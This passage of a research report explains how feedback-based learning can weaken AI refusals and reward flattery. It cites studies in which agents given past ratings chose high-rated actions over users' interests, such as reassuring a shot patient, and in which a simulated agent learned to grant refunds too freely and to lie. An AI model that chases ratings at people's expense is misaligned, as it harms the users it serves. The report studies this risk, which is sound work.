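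Refusals could weaken in the same way. If a user replies to a refusal with "It's fine, I'm a professional", and this lowers the probability of the refusal's opening words from 0.9 to 0.3, those words get an advantage of log(0.3 / 0.9), or about −1.1. The user's argument then affects later conversations as well as the one it was made in, and in a model shared by many users, it could affect people who never made it.

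Kleine Buening and colleagues warn of such steering and suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets feedback. They did not test the risk or the remedy, and their main benchmarks did not measure refusals or flattery.

Shao and colleagues tested agents that learn from feedback through memory, without training. They gave seven leading models records of past actions and how well people had rated them, in 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, reassuring patients had earned good ratings, and the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the models chose an action that favoured high ratings over someone's interests in 71.8% of cases with the records and in none without them. Telling the models to treat the records only as references reduced the figure to 51.4%.

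In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and began to offer refunds too freely. The researchers designed these incentives, and in one version they instructed the simulated customer to reward only lies about the product. The experiments therefore show that agents readily follow bad feedback, but they don't show how often real users would give it.
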